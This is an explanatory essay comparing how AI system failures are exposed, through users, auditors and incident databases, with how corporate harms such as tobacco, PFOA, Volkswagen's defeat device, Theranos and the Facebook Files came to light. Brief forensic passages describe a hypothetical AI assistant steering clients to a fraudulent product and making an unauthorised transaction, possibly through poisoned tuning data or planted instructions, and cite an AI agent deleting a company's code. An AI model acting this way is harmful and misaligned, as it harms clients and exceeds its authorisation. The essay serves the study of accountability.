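# How AI system failures have come to light, compared with how corporate harms were exposed

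## What does it mean for a failure to come to light?

The public learns about AI system failures in many ways. A user posts a screenshot, a reporter tries out a chatbot, a researcher sends a thousand queries and counts the errors, a family sues, an employee leaks a memo, or the developer publishes an account. Most of these routes are older than AI, and they also exposed the conduct of cigarette makers, of the companies that made and used the industrial chemical PFOA, and of Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests.

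In this comparison, an AI system failure is behaviour by an AI system that harms someone, or that its developer or deployer did not intend or would not defend in public. The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it to use, though they may be the same organisation. A corporate harm is injury, deception or lawbreaking by a company, whether or not AI is involved. A channel is a route by which the public learns of an AI system failure or a corporate harm.

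"Incident" is a narrower word, and its definition is disputed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, count alleged harms and near harms that implicate an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that counts events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and classes events that could plausibly do so as "hazards". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) groups harm events with near misses and reports that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. Because a catalogue may include alleged harms, an entry establishes only that somebody made a claim. Before it is listed, that claim must pass several stages, from detection to the catalogue's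 own rules of scope.

### How systems fail, and how companies do

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. It usually chooses words with some randomness, so the same question can produce a sound answer today and a dangerous one tomorrow. When a chatbot fails, the failure is a piece of text, such as an invented fact or encouragement to a user who has written about suicide. The user can see and copy the whole text but doesn't know how often such failures happen.

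A scoring algorithm turns facts about a person, such as income, debts and payment history, into a number that an organisation uses to grant or refuse a loan. A wrong score seldom looks wrong, and the error may show only when someone compares the scores of thousands of people, none of whom sees the others' results.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. An agent fails through its actions, which may leave no text for any customer to read. Wei and Heim list a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The best evidence about an agent is usually the log of its actions, and whoever runs the agent holds that log.

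What an investigator can conclude therefore depends on what they have access to. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) illustrate this in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* with a hypothetical financial advice firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to tune the model, corrupted a document the assistant consults, or planted instructions in a text it read. A model update or a weak check on payments could also be the cause. The firm can read the logs and replay the parts of the system it controls, but it cannot inspect the model's internals, as the model's maker can. A regulator who arrives afterwards has only the harmful outputs, and so reaches a much less confident conclusion.

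A corporate harm consists of decisions made by people who know some things and not others, and who may write down what they know. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay $89 million over the Apple Card, a credit card they offer together. Fortune's *Apple and Goldman Sachs fined $89 million over Apple Card missteps* (2024) reports that, according to the agency, third parties had told the two companies that their process for dealing with disputed charges wasn't ready, and they went ahead with the 2019 launch anyway. A patient customer could have learned from using the card that disputes went unanswered, but not that the companies had been warned.

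AI failures and corporate harms overlap. If a developer releases a system after its own staff have reported a dangerous fault, the system's behaviour is an AI failure, and the release is the kind of decision found in corporate scandals.

### Noticing, publishing, proving, forcing a response

In most cases, exposing a failure involves at least four jobs done by different people, though stories about exposure tend to focus on one hero. Someone notices that something is wrong, and someone makes it public. The person or body that makes it public is the first discloser, who may not be the one who noticed the problem. Someone also has to prove that the problem is real, and someone has to force the organisation responsible to respond.

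Complaints about Apple Card credit limits show how separate these jobs can be. On November 7, 2019, a technology entrepreneur began to complain on Twitter that the card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm. A co-founder of Apple replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife. Within days Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, re-examined both couples' files and raised the two women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped its rule that customers must wait six months before they could appeal.

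Investigators from the New York State Department of Financial Services then collected several thousand pages of records and data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). They used regression, a statistical method, to check whether sex made a difference among applicants who were otherwise alike. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no violation of fair lending law. For every person who had complained to the department, the bank could name the factors behind the decision, such as credit score, debts or missed payments.

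The entrepreneur noticed something and published it, and the bank acted in response to public attention, but the department, which had the data, could not confirm the charge. It did find other failings: poor customer service and decisions that customers could not understand. It also warned that its finding did not disprove a wider problem of unequal access to credit, which it called systemic. If we judged cases only by whether publicity had brought a change, the Twitter thread would count as a complete success.

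One person rarely does all four jobs, partly because people have different access to an AI system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) says that a company's internal teams can see furthest into it, while outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests never bring out. Information about failures is also scattered in older industries. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all the reports and added details to another 7%.

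### Four tests, and an invented lender

Four questions can measure what a channel achieves:

- Detection: did this channel find the failure before any other did?
- Proof: did it show that the failure was real and not a one-off or a misreading?
- Explanation: did it show the cause, or what the company knew and when?
- Consequence: did something change as a result, such as the product, the law or the company's bank balance?

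A channel can pass any one of these and fail the rest. Suppose a lender uses a scoring model to decide on small loans, and the model wrongly refuses people from one group. The lender and its numbers are hypothetical.

An applicant from the group receives a refusal and perhaps a line about insufficient credit history. She may suspect discrimination, but she cannot see that someone outside the group with the same finances got the loan. If she complains in public and others answer with similar stories, she may well pass the test of detection, but the Apple Card case shows that similar stories are not proof of discrimination.

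A tester prepares a thousand applications in 500 matched pairs. Each pair has the same income, debts and payment record, and differs only in details that could reveal the applicant's group to the model, such as the postcode. The model treats both applications alike in 430 pairs. In the other 70 it accepts one and refuses the other, and in 65 of those it refuses the group's member. If the details made no difference, the 70 would split roughly in half, and a split at least as lopsided as 65 to 5 would occur by chance less than once in a trillion attempts. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, recommend this approach to audits in general. The auditor starts by assuming that the model treats the groups alike, then asks whether the results would be too improbable if that were true.

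This proves a pattern, which the applicant could never have done. But Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least to be able to query a system and see its answers. Anyone can do that with a public chatbot, but a lender might not accept a thousand applications from fictitious people. New York's investigators could examine the Apple Card only because a regulator can demand a bank's data.

The tester still does not know why the model behaves like this or whether anyone at the lender was aware of it. An engineer there may have written to her manager four months before the launch that the postcode was lowering the group's scores, and he may have answered that the date could not move. That exchange would pass the test of explanation and make the affair a corporate harm as well as a model failure. It would prove less about the model itself, since the engineer could be mistaken. The exchange and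 the thousand applications would therefore be much stronger evidence together than either would be alone.

Finally, a regulator can order the lender to drop the postcode, pay, and report back. Something similar happened in July 2025, when a student loan company, Earnest Operations, settled with the state of Massachusetts. The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. It said one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest had also sent inaccurate refusal notices, so that applicants could not understand their own creditworthiness, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The line about credit history in the imaginary applicant's notice may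 therefore be unreliable too. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the variable and report regularly on its compliance. The case clearly meets the test of consequence, but it is less clear that it meets the test of proof, because a settlement ends a case before any court tests the allegations.

Whether a regulator can act on a pattern alone also depends on current law. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB removed the "effects test" from the federal rule on equal credit, according to its page on *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy with unequal results even if nobody intended them. The agency will no longer use that kind of statistical analysis under the credit law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The change took effect on July 21. Fair housing groups and others have sued in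 Washington, where written arguments will run into January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports that two more organisations sued in Massachusetts in October and that the rule remained in force in early November. The imaginary lender's thousand applications are still as good evidence of the pattern as before, but a federal case under the credit law would now need evidence of intent, which is more likely to be in the engineer's correspondence. State law may still offer another basis for a case.

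A failure that comes to light can have consequences even if no regulator imposes them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites two cases in which improvement followed disclosure. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers narrowed the error gaps in their systems after an independent audit made the gaps public.

A failure may also never come to light. Mengesha and colleagues describe a type of harm that databases are likely to miss, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Counts of known failures leave such cases out, so they cannot show what share of all failures any channel brings to light.

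### Repeatable outputs and recorded decisions

The lender example suggests one way AI failures may differ from corporate harms. Outsiders can ask a released AI system the same question many times, change one word, and have a sceptical colleague repeat the test. They can't rerun a company's past decision, but the reasons for it may survive in emails, minutes and memories, and a court can compel people to disclose them. A model's output has no simple counterpart to this evidence. Outsiders can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but the reply is another output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

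If the hypothesis is right, users, journalists and auditors should be good at detecting and proving AI system failures but poor at explaining them. Lawsuits and insiders should be useful mainly for explaining both AI failures and corporate harms.

There are good reasons to doubt that repeatability separates AI failures from corporate harms so cleanly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that providers update their models without notice, so a tester who returns a month later may be questioning a different system under the same name. They recommend that investigators keep full transcripts with times and version numbers, but note that outsiders still lack a good way to verify the version. Some corporate harms can also be measured repeatedly. Investigators can test a car's exhaust on the road again, and a chemist can take another water sample.

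AI systems also leave a paper trail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes "black-box" access, which means sending inputs and studying outputs, from "white-box" access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, logs, documentation and the organisation's own records. Much of what would explain a failure is in that last category. Outsiders can seldom see it, and even black-box access to the most advanced systems generally depends on the developer's discretion. When a developer runs a model only inside its own organisation, for tests or its own work, outsiders have no outputs to reproduce either.

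## How were corporate harms exposed?

The best measurements of who exposes corporate harm concern financial fraud. Fraud is a narrow kind of harm, since its victims are mostly investors, but it leaves lawsuits and news stories that researchers can count. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 to identify who exposed each one.

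### Who reveals fraud at large companies

Dyck and colleagues drew their sample from securities class actions, the lawsuits that shareholders bring together when they say a company misled them. Law firms file these almost automatically after a sharp fall in a share price, so the sample was unlikely to miss a fraud big enough to move the price. Weak lawsuits were a bigger concern. From 2,171 suits, the researchers kept only those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped cases that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million. A few more filters left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. These are alleged frauds, because companies settle such suits before a verdict.

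The three researchers read about 800 news articles on each case to find what they call "the initial force that starts the landslide". This was often not the person the press had called the whistleblower, meaning an insider who reports wrongdoing to an authority, the press or the public. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the media had called the whistleblower. A law student and at least one of the researchers judged each case separately, and a year later the researchers judged every case again without consulting their first answers. Companies' shares fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the moment they had picked, which suggests that they usually identified the right moment, though not necessarily the right person.

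In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the fraud. The table gives the shares for the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to cases that cost the company more in fines and settlements.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
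| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| News media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

These figures come from the October 2009 manuscript of the article, which the Journal of Finance published in 2010. They replace those in Dyck and colleagues' 2007 working paper, which credited employees with 19%, industry regulators with 16%, auditors and the media with 14% each, and the SEC, the US regulator of financial markets, with 6%. The row for short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, is the least certain because only five of them came forward. The researchers inferred the other 17 from unusually heavy bets against the company in the months before the news broke.

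No single group dominates in revealing corporate fraud, and the bodies with a formal duty to look for it do rather badly. Dyck and colleagues explain this mainly by access. Employees and industry regulators may come across a fraud in their ordinary work, while lawyers and SEC officials have to look for it. They estimate that a group without direct access to inside information is about 15 percentage points less likely to reveal a given fraud. The effect is no longer statistically significant when they weight cases by size, perhaps because outsiders will put more effort into exposing a huge fraud. Journalists, who gain most from a big story, account for almost a quarter of the weighted total. Money seems to matter for insiders too, since employees reveal a larger share of frauds in healthcare, where they can often claim a legal reward.

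The table measures only something close to detection. Law firms revealed 3% of the frauds, but the researchers point out that lawsuits may still punish wrongdoers and make other people's accusations credible. The study credits one party per case with starting the exposure, so it can't count these effects.

### How much never comes out

It also cannot count frauds that nobody revealed. To estimate those, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms, and its clients included roughly a fifth of large US public companies. After Enron collapsed in late 2001, Andersen did too, and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors, like journalists and short sellers at the time, had strong reasons to search those clients' accounts for similar fraud.

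Suppose that Andersen's clients had committed fraud as often as other companies before the collapse, and that the scrutiny afterwards exposed all of it. The rate of exposed fraud among the former clients is then the true rate. Other companies faced more or less ordinary scrutiny, so:

share of fraud detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

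Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came out between then and the end of 2003. Auditors exposed 21 of these. The published ratio of the other companies' rate to the former Andersen clients' rate, 0.29, corresponds to 7 frauds among the former Andersen clients (2.0%) and 14 among the others (0.6%). The ratio was 0.34 for corrections to past accounts, leaving out clerical errors, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits and 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases. The researchers trust the measures based on auditors and account corrections most, because new auditors would be best at finding those kinds of misconduct. Pooling the two, they estimate that a third of corporate fraud comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. In an average year about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities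 fraud that later came out, so the true share would be about 10%.

Either assumption could fail. Andersen might have had more dishonest clients, but the researchers found no sign of this on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, and by 2004 to 2006 the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, since some fraud must have survived even that scrutiny. The detected share would then be smaller than a third, which is why the researchers treat their estimate of hidden fraud as a minimum. That estimate could also be too high, because a new auditor could blame any doubtful entry on a disgraced predecessor and might have been quicker than usual to call it misconduct. The estimate covers financial misconduct at large US companies two decades ago, and there is no good way to apply it to pollution or unsafe products, let alone AI.

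### When the organisation is the victim

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud, collects cases from its members every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as the next method, internal audit, at 15%. Management review uncovered 13%, and external audit only 2% or 3%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%, so employee tips uncovered roughly one fraud in four. The typical fraud had been running for 12 months when it was discovered.

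The ACFE cases are frauds against the organisation, such as a manager who invents suppliers and pays himself through them. The employer is the victim, so it wants to find out about the fraud and can set up a hotline. ACFE found that organisations with formal reporting channels caught frauds after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without. Once investigators had uncovered a fraud, someone told the organisation's management in 64% of cases and law enforcement in 27%, but the media in only 1%. ACFE's members chose which of their own cases to submit, so these may not be typical.

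A hotline is much less useful to an employee whose own managers are the problem. In the five cases below, the organisation was responsible for the harm and had reasons to keep quiet. The people harmed were mostly customers or neighbours who could not see the organisation's files.

### Tobacco

In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence that smoking was linked to lung cancer, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that it was a cause. Outsiders proved the harm without help from inside the industry, but they couldn't show what the companies knew. In July 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, a large US cigarette maker, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee under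 oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The next month the memo became public, and The New York Times reported on Brown & Williamson's internal papers. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the company, had spent several years sorting its old papers and had secretly copied thousands of pages. Someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz, a professor and anti-smoking campaigner at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz and his colleagues spent a year analysing them and published their findings in a medical journal in 1995 and in a book in 1996. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back from the university and lost.

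The memo became public 31 years after it was written. The copies came from one company, and one man had chosen them, so the rest of the industry could still deny that they reflected what it had known.

In August 1994, the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the main cigarette makers, partly to recover the cost of treating smokers. Their lawyers obtained millions of pages through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. They also fought for years over papers that the companies claimed were confidential between lawyer and client. The companies settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion and agreed to keep their documents in a public depository. That November, the four largest companies settled with 46 other states for at least $206 billion over 25 years.

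Litigation has made public more than 47 million pages of tobacco industry documents, according to *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the groups the companies used to coordinate their response to critics. Researchers were still finding new material two decades later. For *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's private views on nicotine, a few searches for phrases such as "nicotine addiction" returned more than 40,000 results.

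The archive has gaps, though. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* notes that the companies withhold some documents as legally privileged or as trade secrets, including drafts of presentations to a scientific committee. The companies also have a history of destroying documents. And internal documents are better evidence of what people knew and wanted than of what they achieved. The study could show that the companies had coordinated what they told the committee, but not that this had changed its conclusions.

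### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont began using PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, in 1951. By 1961 its own researchers had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1984 the company found PFOA in tap water from nearby communities but did not tell residents.

The farmer Wilbur Tennant was the first to notice a problem, when his cattle began wasting away and dying beside a landfill that DuPont used, but he did not know the cause. In October 1998 he telephoned Robert Bilott, a Cincinnati lawyer whose firm usually defended chemical companies, and in 1999 Bilott sued DuPont on his behalf. A team of vets chosen by DuPont and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) blamed Tennant's care of the animals. Nobody on Tennant's side was looking for the chemical PFOA, because regulators did not restrict it and few people outside the industry had heard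 of it.

In 2000 Bilott saw PFOA mentioned in a letter from DuPont to the EPA. He asked the company for everything it had on the chemical. DuPont refused, a judge ordered it to comply, and Bilott received boxes holding more than 110,000 pages, which he put in order himself. In March 2001 he sent regulators a 972-page letter, including attachments, that set out what DuPont had known. That August he filed a class action for residents whose drinking water contained PFOA. This was 40 years after the first animal results and 17 years after the tap water samples.

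The files showed that DuPont had been worried about PFOA, but not that the chemical had made anyone in Parkersburg ill. Bilott also lacked the decades of independent research that the tobacco lawyers could rely on. Under an unusual clause in the 2004 settlement, DuPont therefore paid for a panel of three epidemiologists, whose conclusions both sides agreed to accept. About 69,000 residents gave blood samples and medical histories. In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney cancer and testicular cancer. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 claims.

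The EPA played a smaller part. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million over allegations that it had failed to report what it knew about the chemical's risks. The agency was acting on information that Bilott had sent it after a farmer went looking for a lawyer.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's deception was easier to catch because any outsider with the right instruments could measure the cars' emissions. In 2006 the company's engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not both satisfy customers and meet US limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. So they wrote software that switched the emission controls fully on only when it detected an official test.

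The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, expected to show that diesel cars sold under strict US rules were clean, and hoped to use the result to press for tighter rules in Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 put portable instruments in the back of three cars and drove the cars on ordinary roads, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW was mostly within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them in the California regulator's laboratory.

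The engineers published these results in May 2014 without naming the manufacturers, and almost nobody outside the field paid attention. Their measurements left little doubt that something was wrong with the two cars, but did not show whether the cause was poor maintenance, poor design or a deliberate choice.

After West Virginia University's road tests found high emissions from Volkswagen diesels, California's Air Resources Board and the EPA questioned the company. Volkswagen offered technical explanations and in December 2014 recalled cars for a software update. The California regulator tested the updated cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much. The regulators could also threaten to refuse approval for the company's 2016 diesel models, which the university could not. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against instructions, told California officials that the cars contained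 software that fully controlled emissions only during tests. The company formally admitted this in early September, and the EPA announced the violation on September 18. Within days Volkswagen had acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and its chief executive had resigned.

Volkswagen's fraud took nine years to come out, and only about 16 months of that came after the engineers had published their results. The documents appeared last, in January 2017, when Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges in the United States and pay $4.3 billion in penalties. The agreed statement of facts traced the software back to 2006 and described how employees had destroyed thousands of documents as the investigation advanced.

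### Theranos

Theranos, a California company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. According to John Carreyrou, the reporter who later broke the story, employees were already faking demonstrations for potential partners in 2006, and Holmes fired the finance chief who objected.

Theranos started testing members of the public in 2013. Patients had little chance of detecting its errors, because a person who receives a wrong potassium level has nothing to compare it with. Laboratory staff could see far more. In the spring of 2014 Tyler Shultz, a young employee whose grandfather sat on the company's board, complained under a false name to New York State's health department about the company's handling of accuracy checks. He then wrote to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, in April about unreliable tests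 and quality controls, received a contemptuous reply from her deputy, and resigned. His complaint to the state did not make the problem public.

A pathologist who blogged about the laboratory business read a magazine profile of Holmes, doubted the company's claims, and contacted Carreyrou at the Wall Street Journal early in 2015. Carreyrou found former employees, including Shultz and a laboratory worker named Erika Cheung, and got them to talk despite threats from the company's lawyers. To get evidence that did not depend on them, he visited doctors whose patients had received alarming results from Theranos and normal ones elsewhere, and had his own blood tested by Theranos and by another laboratory. His first article, published in October 2015, reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos was using its own device for only 15 of the more than 190 tests it sold and running the others on machines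 from ordinary suppliers. The article appeared about nine years after the first faked demonstrations and 18 months after Shultz's email.

Theranos called the article false, and many people believed the company. Federal inspectors, unlike the newspaper, could demand the laboratory's records. They had arrived in September 2015, after Cheung wrote to the agency that oversees US medical laboratories. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". Theranos later canceled two years of results from its own device, and the agency banned Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. The company closed in 2018. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges that concerned patients.

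### The Facebook Files

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager working on election misinformation. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network, where staff posted research and argued about it. She gave them to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing the Facebook Files on September 13, 2021.

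The first article described a programme that shielded millions of prominent users from the company's normal rules. Staff had reviewed it in 2019 and called the favouritism "not publicly defensible". The second article covered research on teenagers who used Instagram, which Facebook owned. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Both internal documents were published about two years after they were written, the shortest delay of the five cases.

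Facebook objected that its researchers had asked the question only of girls who already had such problems, that some of the studies were tiny, and that on most of the issues covered, more teenagers said Instagram helped them than harmed them. These objections have some force, because what girls report in a survey does not establish that Instagram caused their distress. The slides were therefore weaker evidence of harm than road tests of a car or a panel with 69,000 participants. They were much better evidence that managers had been warned and had told the public little about it.

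On September 27 Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen revealed her identity on television on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. The hearing produced few new facts because the documents were already public, but it let her explain how the company ranked posts and why she thought it preferred growth to safety. Senators from both parties agreed with her. She had also filed complaints with the SEC, alleging that Facebook had misled its investors. In October 2023 more than 40 states sued the company, by then renamed Meta, over the effects of its products on young people.

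### Relays, and a written record

As in the Apple Card affair, no single person or channel exposed the harm alone in any of the five cases. Tennant needed a lawyer, the engineers in West Virginia needed a regulator, and the staff at Theranos needed both a reporter and an inspector. At several points the process nearly failed. Shultz complained to a state agency more than a year before the first article, and the Volkswagen measurements were openly available for 16 months before the public noticed them.

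The order in which evidence came out varied with the kind of harm. Outsiders could measure lung cancer rates and exhaust fumes, so in those cases proof came early and the company's knowledge came out later. At Facebook, the evidence was mostly inside the company, so the documents came out first, and people are still arguing about the harm itself.

In every case, though, written records turned a suspicion of harm into evidence of concealment. Sometimes an insider copied them, and sometimes a court, a prosecutor or an inspector demanded them. The study of financial fraud credits only one party with starting each case. Under that rule, Bilott might appear as the revealer of the PFOA affair, but Minnesota's lawyers would not appear in the tobacco case, although they obtained most of the evidence.

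Five cases can't establish how corporate harms are usually exposed, and these five became famous partly because the documents were so damaging. If companies that write less down are harder to expose, they are also less likely to be included in any list of known cases.

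## What do the incident databases show about who reports AI failures?

Researchers who study corporate fraud can start from shareholder lawsuits. Those who study AI failures have no comparable record and have to use incident databases, where most entries began as news stories. How cases get into these databases affects what they can show about who exposes AI failures.

### How three databases collect cases

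Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID), modeling it on aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish what they find, but the AIID has no investigators. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. By mid-2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them (84%) from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to have come across an article and sent it in, though some set up keyword alerts or searched for cases. Most submissions are news articles, but the editors also accept academic papers, court filings and social media posts.

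AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way. Members of the public submit cases, mostly from the news and trade press, and people review them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which covers a "sudden" event that "becomes public". This definition excludes harms that build up over years or stay private.

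The OECD's monitor automatically takes clusters of articles from a news-tracking service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. By mid-2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, about ten times as many entries as the AIID. Much of the difference comes from the method. The software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published months later may count as a new incident. The monitor also includes general articles about a type of harm.

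Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For 2025, the OECD monitor returned 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories. The AIID returned 12 matches, six of which concerned individual people. Li and colleagues left the OECD monitor out of their study of 499 generative AI incidents because nobody checks its entries by hand and its definition of an incident is broader. It tends to dominate the data of researchers who do use it. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

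All three databases depend on journalists, so a failure that no reporter writes about will probably never become an entry, whoever noticed it first. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) write in *From Incidents to Insights* that contributors send the AIID only a very small fraction of the incidents the media report, and that almost all the articles they send are in English.

The habits of a few people also shape the AIID. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents and found that a handful of contributors, all current or former AIID editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. One of these editors reported that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. Seven incidents concerned police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound, and the researchers suspect that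 this partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors.

Changes in the AIID's annual totals can be a misleading measure of trends in AI harm. The database took in fewer reports in 2022, and *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes the dip to a problem with data collection, not to fewer incidents. The paper is a student project that has not been peer-reviewed, but its explanation is worth taking seriously.

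### Who disclosed 202 incidents

The databases have no standard field for who first made an incident public. In *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) identified this themselves. In September 2024 they downloaded 622 AIAAIC entries dated 2023 or 2024 and kept the 210 that AIAAIC had labelled as privacy or ethical issues. They added six newer entries over the following weeks, then removed duplicates and cases without a verified harm, risk or public concern, which left 202. Two researchers independently recorded who had "initially reported or revealed the incident to the public" for each entry, then settled their disagreements.

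| Who disclosed the incident | Incidents | Share of the 202 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| Outside investigators and authorities (total) | 108 | 53% |
| – Mass media | 49 | 24% |
| – Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| – Researchers and fact checkers | 22 | 11% |
| Organisations involved with the system (total) | 13 | 6% |
| – Developers | 6 | 3% |
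| – Deployers | 4 | 2% |
| – Holders of large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Insiders and hackers (total) | 5 | 2% |
| – Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
| – Hackers who look for security flaws to get them fixed | 2 | 1% |
| No source stated | 14 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because Hadan and colleagues could credit several parties for one incident. For example, the media, the authorities and the researchers together received 117 credits for 108 incidents.

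The clearest result is that AI developers disclosed very few incidents themselves. Hadan and colleagues held developers and their partners at least partly responsible for 67 of the incidents, but credited developers with disclosing only six. Even if all six were among those 67, someone else must have exposed the other 61.

Developers and deployers seldom say much after an incident either. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tried to tag official responses from the organisations responsible. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of a response. Many recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners or legislators, and others quoted a spokesperson who had answered a journalist. Only five were official statements that an organisation had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted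 racist messages within a day of its launch, and a report by the operator of a security robot that had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The organisations promised to improve but explained little about what they had learned.

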